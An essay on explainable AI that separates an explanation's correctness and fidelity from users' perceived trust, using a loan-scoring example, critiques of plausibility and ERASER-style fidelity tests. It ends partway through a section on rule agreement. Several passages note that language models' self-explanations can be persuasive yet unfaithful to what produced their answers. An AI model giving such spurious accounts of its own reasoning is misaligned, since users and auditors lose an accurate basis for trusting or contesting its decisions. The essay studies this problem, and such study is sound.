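# Trustworthy Explanations and Trusted Explanations: Correctness, Fidelity and Users' Trust in AI

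## What an explanation, its fidelity and a user's trust are

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why an AI system reached a decision. The demand for it comes mostly from the use of neural networks. A large network contains billions of numerical parameters, and neither its users nor its builders can read the reasons for a decision from them, as they could from a short list of rules. Researchers therefore attach an explanation to the decision, which is a statement, highlight or rule presented as the reason for it.

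Whether an explanation is true of the system and whether people believe it are separate questions, but the field's vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Even the word "explanation" has no settled meaning. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's name for a word into which people pack several meanings. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know what purpose the manoeuvre served, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Each would call the answer an explanation, but might find the others' answers useless.

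### Forms of explanation

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single decision and global if it covers the whole model. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that a small decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions, serves as its own global explanation because a reader can take in the entire tree. Readers can't take in a large network this way, and most methods for explaining one produce a local explanation after the fact ("post hoc"), using a procedure separate from the model.

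One common form of explanation marks the parts of the input that mattered. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, reproduce an example in which a system judges a beer review on appearance, smell and palate, and picks out the phrases behind each judgement. On an image, the marking is a heat-map. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, separate attributions, which give every input feature a numerical weight, from rationales, which only single out a set of features as important. Developers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the few features with the highest weights. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe heat-maps as claims about which parts of the input were more relevant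 to the decision than others, and such claims can be false.

Another form is a simple rule that imitates the model. The best-known method is LIME, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets out as follows. Let *f* be the complex model, *x* the case that needs explaining, and *g* a candidate simple model, such as a short linear formula or a small decision tree. LIME chooses

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

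where π<sub>x</sub> defines a neighbourhood around *x*, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* within that neighbourhood, and Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is. Because the sum penalises complexity, the procedure may settle on a readable rule in preference to one that matches the model more closely.

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, called self-explanations. A model can write one after answering or show its reasoning on the way to the answer (a "chain of thought"). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that such text can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss an older design, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people wrote. Its output tends to resemble those explanations, but nothing guarantees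 that it describes how the model being explained made its decision.

### A loan model and two explanations

Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant by adding 0.6 for a good postcode, 0.3 for steady income and 0.1 for no earlier default on a debt, and approves the loan if the total is 0.5 or more. The model approves an applicant who has all three. Explanation A for the approval is "postcode", and explanation B is "steady income and no earlier default".

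Explanation B is false because it presents the applicant's steady income and clean record as what secured the approval. Both facts are true and add to the score, but the model approves nobody without the good postcode, however steady their income or clean their record. B still sounds better because a careful lender would look at income and record, whereas a postcode looks like prejudice or noise.

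US lending law draws much the same line, but only for refusals and other adverse decisions, so the applicant above would not receive a notice of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the credit rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons on a refusal notice to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender uses a scoring system, the notice must include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose the actual reasons even when their connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, as with "age of automobile", so a bank may not replace an odd-looking true reason with a respectable false one.

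### Correctness, fidelity, plausibility and decision accuracy

An explanation is correct when it is true of the process that produced the decision. Fidelity requires the explanation to be complete as well as correct, meaning that it also gives enough information to compute the model's output for a given input. These definitions follow Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), who use the term "soundness" for correctness in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*. They treat interpretability, or how well a person can understand the explanation, as a separate property with its own components.

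By this standard, B is incorrect. A is correct, but whether it is complete depends on what it has to explain. "Postcode" is enough to work out the decision, which depends only on the postcode, but not the score, to which the income and the clean record also contributed. Computed tests of fidelity can measure such differences.

Other writers define fidelity differently. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), leaving out secondary factors lowers an explanation's completeness but not its fidelity, as long as what remains is true of the model. Gilpin and colleagues, by contrast, equate faithfulness with completeness and reserve "accuracy" for whether the explanation is true. Many technical papers call fidelity "faithfulness", and Shanklin and colleagues observe that the literature also uses "fidelity" and "completeness" as synonyms for faithfulness, so readers have to check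 each paper's definition.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg say the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues say its behaviour on a particular input. The difference matters for rules that imitate a model, because researchers often score a rule's fidelity as the share of decisions on which it agrees with the model. Two systems might reach the same answers in different ways, and Jacovi and Goldberg note that inferring shared reasoning from shared answers is an assumption. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of fidelity is not fully specified, and they prove that accepted measures of it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This is a problem for anyone auditing a large network, but B is still unfaithful, because it misdescribes both the behaviour and the workings of a loan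 model simple enough to read in full. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat fidelity as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it describes the system correctly. Researchers measure it by asking people or, with less effort, by computing the overlap between the features that an explanation marks and those that human annotators marked. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers with some quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than used any of the other eleven criteria in the review.

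Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show how much plausibility and fidelity can differ. The system highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because a sensible-looking highlight signals a good answer. The highlighted text played no special part in the decision, so an explanation can be useful to people even when it is false. Experiments on actual classifiers also show a difference between plausibility and fidelity, though less starkly. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared training methods in a setting where a model could exploit a shortcut, a feature that merely happens to accompany the right answer. Two methods raised plausibility more consistently than they raised fidelity, and another made the model more robust to the shortcut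 while fidelity fell.

Decision accuracy is whether the system's decision or answer is right about the world, which is separate from the correctness of an explanation. For the loan, it might mean whether the applicant goes on to repay, but neither repayment nor default would change the fact that A is true and B is false. Gilpin and colleagues describe a medical case in which a heat-map over a cancer image highlights the name of the hospital. If the model did use the name to reach its diagnosis, the explanation is correct and the model is faulty. Likewise, a sound argument for the right answer can be a false account of how the model reached it. The researcher Oana-Maria Camburu guards against confusing the two in a definition of faithfulness quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023).

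### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude we have towards people who we hope will be trustworthy, and trustworthiness as a property. Research on automation has adopted the same distinction. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) start from Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they can't observe an attitude, so they usually ask users about their trust in a questionnaire. The result is best called perceived trust.

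Studies have used the word "trust" for both an attitude and a behavior, and Scharowski and colleagues compare two such studies. Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine and measured trust by how often they followed the machine's prediction, which they did more often when given explanations. Cheng and colleagues had people study an algorithm for university admissions and measured trust with a survey scale, and explanations did not change the scores. The two results may not conflict, since the first study measured behavior and the second measured attitude.

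Trust and reliance are only loosely related. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect whether people rely on a system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that people may also have to use a system they distrust.

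Adopting an explanation can mean either accepting it as true or accepting the decision it supports. A loan officer might well believe explanation A and overrule the approval because of it. The rate at which users accept decisions also does not show whether they accept the right ones. Discrimination is a more informative measure. It is the share of right decisions that users accept minus the share of wrong decisions that they accept, so someone who accepts everything scores zero.

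*The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trustworthiness as the property of a system that justifies placing trust in it. It adds that trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, since people can trust a system that is not very trustworthy and fail to trust one that is. Some philosophers object that we can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because it cannot understand our vulnerability or betray us. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) still speaks of trust in AI, to which people attribute intent, and calls that trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

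### Two uses of "trustworthiness"

Researchers use "trustworthiness" in two incompatible ways when they apply it to explanations. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations with users, defines an explanation's trustworthiness as how trustworthy study participants judge it to be. The paper lists fidelity separately and notes that an experimenter can alter an explanation's trustworthiness by changing its correctness or, more subtly, its tone. Luo and colleagues likewise hold that an explanation method is trustworthy to the degree that its users trust it, and they treat the term as close in meaning to plausibility. In this sense, B is probably the more trustworthy explanation of the loan, and warmer wording would make it even more trustworthy.

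Elsewhere "trustworthy" refers to the relation between the explanation and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use the word "faithful" for this and note that some authors say "trustworthy" instead. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), on networks that process graphs, describes faithfulness as a widespread way to estimate an explanation's trustworthiness, and checks whether the explanation contains all and only the elements responsible for the prediction. *LExT* (2025), a framework for scoring the trustworthiness of written explanations, includes faithfulness in its assessment. In this sense A is the trustworthy explanation, and changing B's tone could not make B more trustworthy.

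A finding that a method "improves the trustworthiness of explanations" may mean that people's opinions changed or that the explanations match the model better. Official guidance from NIST (2021), the US standards institute, avoids this ambiguity by using other words. It lists as separate principles that explanations should be understandable to their users and that they should correctly reflect the system's process.

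There is good reason to call the participants' verdict perceived trust and to keep "trustworthiness" for an explanation's capacity to do what people rely on it for, which is to state truly what produced the decision. Luo and colleagues, who call the participants' verdict trustworthiness, warn that a highly trustworthy method without faithfulness could be a worst case, because it would supply convincing explanations for inaccurate or biased predictions. Their usage requires calling this misleading method trustworthy. Gilpin and colleagues can call it "trusted but not trustworthy" only because they do not define trustworthiness by users' trust.

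## The argument for judging an explanation by correctness and fidelity

The argument takes "trustworthy" to mean able to do what people rely on a thing for, and it has five steps.

1. Anyone who offers an explanation of an AI system's decision makes a claim about that system, namely that certain factors or a certain line of reasoning produced the decision.
2. A thing is trustworthy for a task if it is capable of doing that task.
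3. The task of an explanation of a decision is to state truly what produced it.
4. The trustworthiness of the explanation therefore depends on its truth to the system. It has to be correct, and a reader who needs the whole account needs fidelity.
5. A user's trust is an attitude of the user. It can rise or fall while the explanation and the system stay the same, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for the explanation's trustworthiness.

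Much of this argument follows from how "trustworthy" is defined. A researcher who uses the word for whatever study participants trust could accept the same facts and describe them differently. The substantive premise is that the purpose of an explanation is to state what produced the decision. People also want explanations so they can learn, justify themselves or decide what to do next, and most objections to the argument appeal to one of these purposes.

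Jin, Li and Hamarneh defend the premise in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*. They compare an explanation method to a telescope or an MRI scanner, which shows what would otherwise stay hidden. An explanation should therefore be judged against the model's decision process, not against what people expected to see. They also point out that people normally take someone's explanation to reflect how that person actually decided, and that users make the same assumption about AI whether or not they have technical training. If so, users rely on explanations to be true of the system even when the developer had another purpose in mind.

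The research literature has paid little attention to whether that reliance is safe. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) started from 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed it in the context of transparency and explainability, the most common setting. Many of the 108 assumed that explanations build trust, but few examined whether the explanations were accurate. Duenser and Douglas add that because users see only the explanation, they still have to trust the developer to represent the system accurately.

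### Trust in a contract

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg argue that trust in an AI model is always trust that it will do something in particular, such as give right answers or not discriminate by race. They call each such expectation a contract, even if it is unwritten. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain it. A user trusts the model to that contract if the user believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust in this sense requires risk, so an experiment that only asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness.

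Their example of a poor model shows why the contract matters. Suppose a model does no better than chance when choosing between two answers. Users may still have reason to trust some of its answers, because its errors may follow a pattern that an explanation can reveal. For example, a credit-scoring model may do better for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that shows this lets a loan officer tell which scores to rely on, although the model's overall accuracy has not changed. This only helps if the explanation is correct, because an officer who learned a false pattern would rely on the wrong scores with more confidence than before.

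Trust in a model is unwarranted when it is not caused by the model's trustworthiness. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues illustrate this with an attractive interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better interfaces, so the two often go together, but the interface does not make the model more accurate. Making the model worse would reduce a user's trust if that trust came from the model's performance, but not if it came from the interface, so trust based on the interface is unwarranted. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

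Whether trust is warranted therefore depends on what caused it, not on how things turn out. Sociologists, by contrast, often call trust in a person justified if the person did not betray it. On the causal definition, someone's trust in an excellent model can be unwarranted even if it never harms them, because they would also have trusted a bad model with the same interface.

The definition suggests a test with three steps:

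1. Measure how much users trust the model.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it or by replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure the trust again.

The size of the change in trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Even the best questionnaire cannot show this with a single measurement, because warranted and unwarranted trust may produce the same score.

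### Applying the test to explanations

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues treat explanation as one way people come to trust or distrust a model. Applying their scheme to explanations themselves is a further step. The contract would be "this explanation states what produced this decision". An experimenter would measure how firmly users believe the explanation, replace it with a less faithful one without changing the model or its decision, and measure their belief again. If their belief did not change, it was unwarranted, even if the original explanation was true.

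The test needs some adjustment, however, because changing an explanation's fidelity usually means changing its content, which also affects how plausible it sounds. If the true reason is odd, replacing a plausible false reason with it would raise fidelity but probably lower users' belief. Belief would change a good deal, but because of plausibility rather than because users noticed the fidelity. The test therefore has to check that belief rises with fidelity, not just how much it changes, and the experimenter has to keep the competing explanations about equally plausible or vary plausibility separately.

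Users also need some way to learn about fidelity. Someone who sees one decision with one explanation can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes two sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when it rests on visible reasoning, as when patients trust a doctor for citing respectable studies, and extrinsic when it rests on observed behaviour, such as the doctor's long record of correct diagnoses. A user who cannot inspect a model might still have extrinsic trust in its explanations if an auditor had tested their fidelity and published the results. For that trust to be warranted, the test cases have to resemble those the user will meet, and only an explanation method capable of maintaining the contract should be able to pass.

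### Engineering for trustworthiness

Since trust and trustworthiness can differ, developers have to choose which to aim for. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) chose trustworthiness in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability: Why to Engineer for Trustworthiness*. They called the widespread assumption that explanations facilitate trust the "explainability-trust hypothesis", and found the experimental results on it mixed. According to Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, one reason Kästner, Langer and colleagues considered is that an explanation may reveal faults in a system that users would otherwise have missed, which gives them a reason not to trust it.

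If that is right, a fall in trust after an explanation may mean that the explanation succeeded in exposing a fault in the system. Developers who want only a higher trust score would count this as a failure, and could raise the score by making the explanation less revealing. If they aimed for trustworthiness instead, they would fix the fault and let users decide how much to trust the system. Users may then go on distrusting a system that has become sound, which a company selling it will not welcome.

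Visser and colleagues find a tendency to aim for more trust even in the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin described how explanations help people decide when not to trust a prediction, and gave an example in which an explanation exposes a wrong causal relation. But in their summary they spoke of "getting humans to trust" machine learning, provided the explanations are "faithful and intelligible". Lowering trust in all decisions would be no better, since people would then reject right decisions along with wrong ones. Visser and colleagues argue that users need to be able to recognise reasons not to rely on a particular decision. They suggest treating distrust as a separate dimension that can coexist with trust, as in "trust but verify", although they acknowledge that psychologists have done little to test this view.

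### From fidelity to adoption

One could go further than the five-step argument and claim that high fidelity leads users to adopt an explanation and the decision it supports. That claim holds only if a faithful explanation lets users predict what the system will do, successful prediction leads them to accept the explanation, and acceptable reasons lead them to accept the decision. In each case, users may not respond as a reasonable user should.

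By the definition of fidelity, an ideal reader could use a faithful explanation to predict the system's behaviour. Actual readers may find the explanation too long or too technical to use, and a local explanation gives little basis for predicting behaviour on very different cases. Successful prediction also doesn't prove fidelity. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well people can predict a model's outputs, and Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on simulatability alone. A user may be predicting successfully from something that happens to accompany good performance, such as a polished interface, and will then predict wrongly when the interface is polished but the performance is poor.

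**From prediction to acceptance of the explanation.** Users should treat successful predictions as evidence for an explanation, but it is doubtful that they do. The evidence is strong if rival explanations would have predicted something else. With the loan model, an applicant with a good postcode and irregular income would distinguish the true explanation from the false one, whereas an applicant with every advantage would not. Few users can choose cases that distinguish explanations, and many just read the reason for a decision and move on. If they also start by assuming that explanations reflect the decision process, as Jin and colleagues hold, they will have accepted the explanation before they predict anything.

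Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues set two conditions for intrinsic trust. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process has to match the user's prior idea of good reasoning. A faithful explanation helps only with the first condition. If a text classifier bases its decisions on the number of commas, a faithful explanation would reveal this, and anyone who considers commas irrelevant should then distrust the classifier. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted meaningful words might lead them to trust it. Higher fidelity should therefore increase adoption when the model's reasons are good and reduce it when they are bad. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* calls users' distrust in the second case warranted and considers it desirable, because it lets people use an imperfect system while avoiding its faults.

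Checking an explanation against the user's prior ideas also has limits. A layperson may follow every branch of a small decision tree on a specialist subject without knowing whether its reasoning is good. Experts have prior ideas to check it against, but those ideas can be wrong. If a model has found a real regularity that nobody knew about, a faithful explanation of a correct decision will look implausible, and an expert may reject it.

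A study by Jin and colleagues provides some evidence on how experts respond to reasons they find acceptable. In it, 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons made an initial judgement, saw the AI's grade with a heat-map, and then made a final decision. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when the final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for the difficulty of the scan also suggested that surgeons were more likely to agree with the AI when they found the heat-map more plausible.

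The result is loosely consistent with the third link. The surgeons were not randomly assigned plausible and implausible maps, and a surgeon who already agreed with the grade may have rated the map as more plausible for that reason. Agreement is also not the same as acceptance because, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, a surgeon could reject the AI's advice and independently arrive at the same grade. Most importantly, the surgeons rated plausibility, so their ratings do not show how they would have responded to a difference in fidelity.

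Even if every link holds, the user can still adopt a wrong decision. A model might examine the tumour, as a neurosurgeon would, but grade it wrongly. A faithful heat-map would highlight the tumour. The surgeon would find this sensible and might take it as support for the grade, although a heat-map shows only where the relevant information lay, not how the model interpreted it. A correct explanation could therefore encourage the surgeon to adopt the wrong grade. A more complete explanation that also described how the model interpreted the tissue would give the surgeon a better chance of noticing the error.

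### Why plausibility is a poor target

Jin and colleagues argue against using plausibility as a criterion for choosing or training explanation methods, even if plausible explanations lead people to accept decisions. They use "misleading explanation" only for a plausible explanation of a wrong decision. Because the term depends on whether the decision is correct, a misleading explanation can still be faithful, like the heat-map over the wrongly graded tumour.

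Their mathematical argument concerns complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Let $p_A$ be the AI's accuracy and $p_H$ the person's. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and $\beta$ the share of its wrong answers. Suppose, as they do for simplicity, that a person who rejects the AI's answer decides independently of it. The accuracy of the pair is then

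$$p_T=\alpha\,p_A+p_H\left[(1-\alpha)\,p_A+(1-\beta)(1-p_A)\right]$$

If the plausibility of explanations has no connection with whether the AI is right, a person who goes by plausibility will accept right and wrong answers at the same rate $a$. The formula then reduces to

$$p_T=a\,p_A+(1-a)\,p_H$$

which is a weighted average of the two accuracies and can never exceed the higher one. Making all explanations more plausible raises $a$, and at best the person ends up accepting everything and matching the AI's accuracy. At that point, as Jin and colleagues observe, the person and the explanation add nothing to what the AI would achieve on its own.

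Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If the person accepts 90% of the AI's answers regardless of their quality, the pair is right 79% of the time. If the person accepts 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the pair is right 85.8% of the time. Discrimination, $\alpha-\beta$, has to be above zero for the pair to be right more often than either member alone, but a small positive value may not be enough. If the person accepts 60% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, the pair is right 77.4% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

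In practice, plausibility may not accompany correct predictions. In an earlier study of two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. In the newer paper, they compared 16 explanation methods on 370 brain-scan predictions and found that methods with higher average plausibility also produced a larger share of misleading explanations. This second finding is less informative than the first. With the model and its errors fixed, a method that makes explanations more plausible in general will also make explanations of wrong predictions more plausible, and their definition counts these as misleading.

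Developers sometimes defend plausibility by arguing that training for it produces better models. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* accepts that it can, but attributes the gain to the model. If the explanation method has no adjustable parts, such as a fixed procedure for computing a heat-map, training can raise plausibility only by getting the model to use the features that people use. That may well be worth doing, but it doesn't improve the explanation method. If the developer instead keeps the model fixed and selects or trains the explanation method for plausibility, the explanations will look more reasonable, but the model's decisions will not change.

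Jin and colleagues still see a use for people's judgements of plausibility. A user with a suspicion about a decision can check it against the explanation, much as a scientist checks a hypothesis with a statistical test. This works only if nobody designed the explanation to favour a particular answer, just as a test that favours one hypothesis in advance is worthless as evidence for it. An implausible explanation may then point to a bias or an error in the model.

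### Explanations that nobody understands

One objection is that a perfectly faithful explanation is useless to people who cannot understand it. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, in which Meske and colleagues propose a kind of system they call Explanatory AI, gives this some support, based on interviews and observations with six nursing staff in German home care. The staff preferred concrete examples related to the patient or task at hand, and could not understand technical explanations, even correct ones. The fieldwork shows that nurses want help in a form they can use. But it dealt largely with everyday needs such as training and documentation, so it reveals less about what they would want to know if an AI system had made a disputed decision about a patient.

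The objection is right that fidelity is not enough to make an explanation useful. Under the conditions set out by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, a user who does not understand the reasoning cannot gain intrinsic trust from it. But an explanation that a patient cannot understand may still be true, and an auditor may be able to use it. Replacing it with a false explanation that the patient can follow would not help the patient understand the decision either.

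An explanation can also be intelligible without being plausible. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that tells bees from flies in photographs and recognises a bee by the flower beside it. A heat-map over the flower puzzles the viewer, who cannot tell what the model found there. If a caption adds that the model used the flower, the viewer understands the decision and also sees that the reason is bad.

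Besides leaving out detail, an explanation can help readers without misinforming them by restating the model's reasoning more simply. Meske and colleagues allow such a restatement if it preserves the structure that mattered for the decision and is marked as an approximation. They do not allow it to add reasons or causal relations that the model did not use. They would let domain experts and the organisation deploying the system decide which factors an explanation must always mention.

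Sometimes no amount of goodwill will produce an intelligible explanation in the time available. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model explanation as a search for a concept that both parties already know and that connects with the matter to be explained. The explainer tries one concept after another. If the explainer has $N_R$ concepts, all connected with one another, and shares $N_K$ of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts before one succeeds is

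$$E(T)=\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}$$

Finding a shared concept among 100 takes 50 attempts on average if there is only one, but ten if there are nine. Each failed attempt also gives both parties reason to lower their estimate of how much they share, so giving up can be rational even when a usable connection exists. This can happen in the model even though both parties are honest and communicate perfectly.

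Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust a system because nobody can explain it to them. They consider such trust an inferior substitute for an explanation because users cannot apply or adapt the knowledge on their own, and they warn that language models can offer compelling but spurious explanations instead. This limit is a reason to admit that no usable explanation is available and to offer other grounds for trust, such as a tested record of performance, but it does not make a false explanation more trustworthy.

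### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

A faithful explanation of a bad model does not make the model's decision right, as in the case of the hospital's name on the cancer image. The argument for fidelity is compatible with this. Meske and colleagues recount that in 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout distinguished explaining what a program does from justifying it by showing that its behaviour is appropriate. An accurate account of the comma-counting classifier explains its decisions well but gives nobody a reason to accept them.

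Such an account is valuable because it exposes the bad reason to someone who can object to it. But when the reasons look acceptable and the decision is still wrong, as with the tumour, a faithful explanation may not alert the user. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that truthfulness and the avoidance of misleading explanations are distinct aims, and that improving the first may not be enough to achieve the second. They would make truthfulness a minimum requirement and have developers measure and reduce misleading explanations as well. They also suggest telling users how often misleading explanations occur, as one would tell them a system's error rate, and showing the second most likely answer with its own explanation so that users can compare it with the favoured one.

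### Usefulness in place of fidelity

A more radical proposal is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) advocates focusing on the "actionability" of language models' self-explanations, meaning their ability to help people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. It describes these explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and suggests that people assess them as arguments. In medicine, a model might set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

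The paper is not entirely consistent about the role of fidelity. In the main text, Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. In the conclusion, however, they advocate moving beyond plausibility and faithfulness as the primary objectives, and say that self-explanations are valuable because they are useful for decisions.

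Which position is right depends on the contract. The doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against the patient's records and the medical literature, and whether the evidence is sound does not depend on what happened inside the model. The argument can therefore be a trustworthy guide to the evidence even if it is not a true account of the model's decision. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want self-explanations to help developers, regulators and affected people audit and contest automated decisions, and for that purpose the explanation has to be true of the model. An auditor cannot find out whether a model used a patient's race from a sound medical argument that the model did not follow.

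### What an explanation has to be faithful to

Meske and colleagues use the term "reference object" for whatever an explanation has to match, and they point out that there need not be a decision model to match. If their kind of system explains the output of a separate decision model, the reference object is that model's decision logic, and the factors that the explanation presents as decisive must have been decisive. If the system stands alone and explains a subject such as wound care, the reference object is the source evidence and the body of knowledge it draws on. Neither reference object is the internal computation of the language model that writes the text.

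This widens the notion of fidelity, and the five-step argument can accommodate it if the contract is specified. An explanation of wound care is trustworthy if it represents its sources faithfully. It makes no claim about how an AI system reached a decision, so testing it against the language model's internal workings would not show whether it is trustworthy. Meske and colleagues also distinguish fidelity from factual truth, since an explanation may exactly reproduce sources that are mistaken.

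An explanation can mislead users if it moves from one reference object to the other without telling them. Suppose one model recommends a change of dosage and a language model then writes an explanation from the clinical guidelines. Every sentence may be faithful to the guidelines, and the dosage may even be the one they recommend. But if the text presents the guidelines as the reason for the recommendation when the dosing model reached it in some other way, the text misrepresents the decision. A doctor would have good grounds to believe the medical claims but not the account of how the model reached its recommendation.

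## How fidelity is tested by computation

A researcher can test an explanation by running the model on altered inputs as often as necessary, without asking anyone's opinion of the explanation. If the explanation cites certain features, the researcher changes those features, or all the others, and checks whether the decision changes. If the explanation is a rule, the researcher applies the rule and the model to the same cases and compares the answers. These tests measure fidelity to the model's behaviour and give only indirect evidence of how it works internally.

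### Keeping and removing the cited features

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made up of seven text datasets, give simple formulas for two feature tests. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer when it sees the whole input $x$, and let $r$ be the features that the explanation cites. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

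$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the input without the cited features. Comprehensiveness, which other papers call necessity, should be high, because a model that relied on the cited features should lose confidence without them. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because it measures how much confidence the model loses when it sees only the cited features.

The loan applicant from the first section has a good postcode (0.6), steady income (0.3) and no earlier default (0.1). The model approves any applicant who scores 0.5 or more. In the table, the score is used as the model's confidence, and removed features are set to 0. The last row turns each explanation into a rule for approving applicants.

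| Test | A: "postcode" | B: "steady income and no earlier default" |
|---|---|---|
| Score with only the cited features | 0.6, approved | 0.4, refused |
| Score without the cited features | 0.4, refused | 0.6, approved |
| Comprehensiveness (high is good) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sufficiency (low is good) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rule agrees with the model | 8 of 8 possible applicants | 4 of 8 possible applicants |

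Explanation A passes both feature tests and B fails both. But an explanation that listed all three features would get perfect scores of 1.0 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency. "Postcode and no earlier default" would also beat A, with 0.7 and 0.3, although the clean record never changes a decision. Researchers therefore have to limit the length of the explanations they compare. When a method gives every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues either keep only the highest-weighted words, up to the average number that human annotators marked, or take the mean of the scores for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

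On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness in this averaged form. Attention weights, which the network assigns to words as it processes a text, scored 0.129, and random weights scored 0.058. Attention weights were therefore less faithful than LIME by this measure, but they were more plausible, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 for agreement with the passages that people had marked. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their formulas are the best available, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

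The removal test can miss a sufficient cause when a decision has more than one. Suppose another lender approves anyone with either a good postcode or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. "Postcode" is enough for approval, but removing it changes nothing because the guarantor remains. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* proves a version of this for networks that process graphs. A classifier accepts any graph with at least one edge (a link between two points). In a graph with several edges, one edge is a sufficient explanation, but its necessity is zero. The paper's faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero whenever either is zero, so the explanation scores zero overall.

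Sufficiency alone may also fail to distinguish between classifiers. A second classifier might accept a graph only if every point has an edge. A single edge with its two endpoints satisfies both classifiers, so the smallest sufficient explanation does not show which one made the decision. Logicians use a stricter standard, the prime implicant, which requires the cited features to remain sufficient when any of the others are put back. "Postcode" meets this standard in the loan model because the score is 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which other features are present.

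### Agreement between a rule and the model

To score a rule $g$ against a model $f$ on $n$ cases, a researcher counts how often they give the same answer:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

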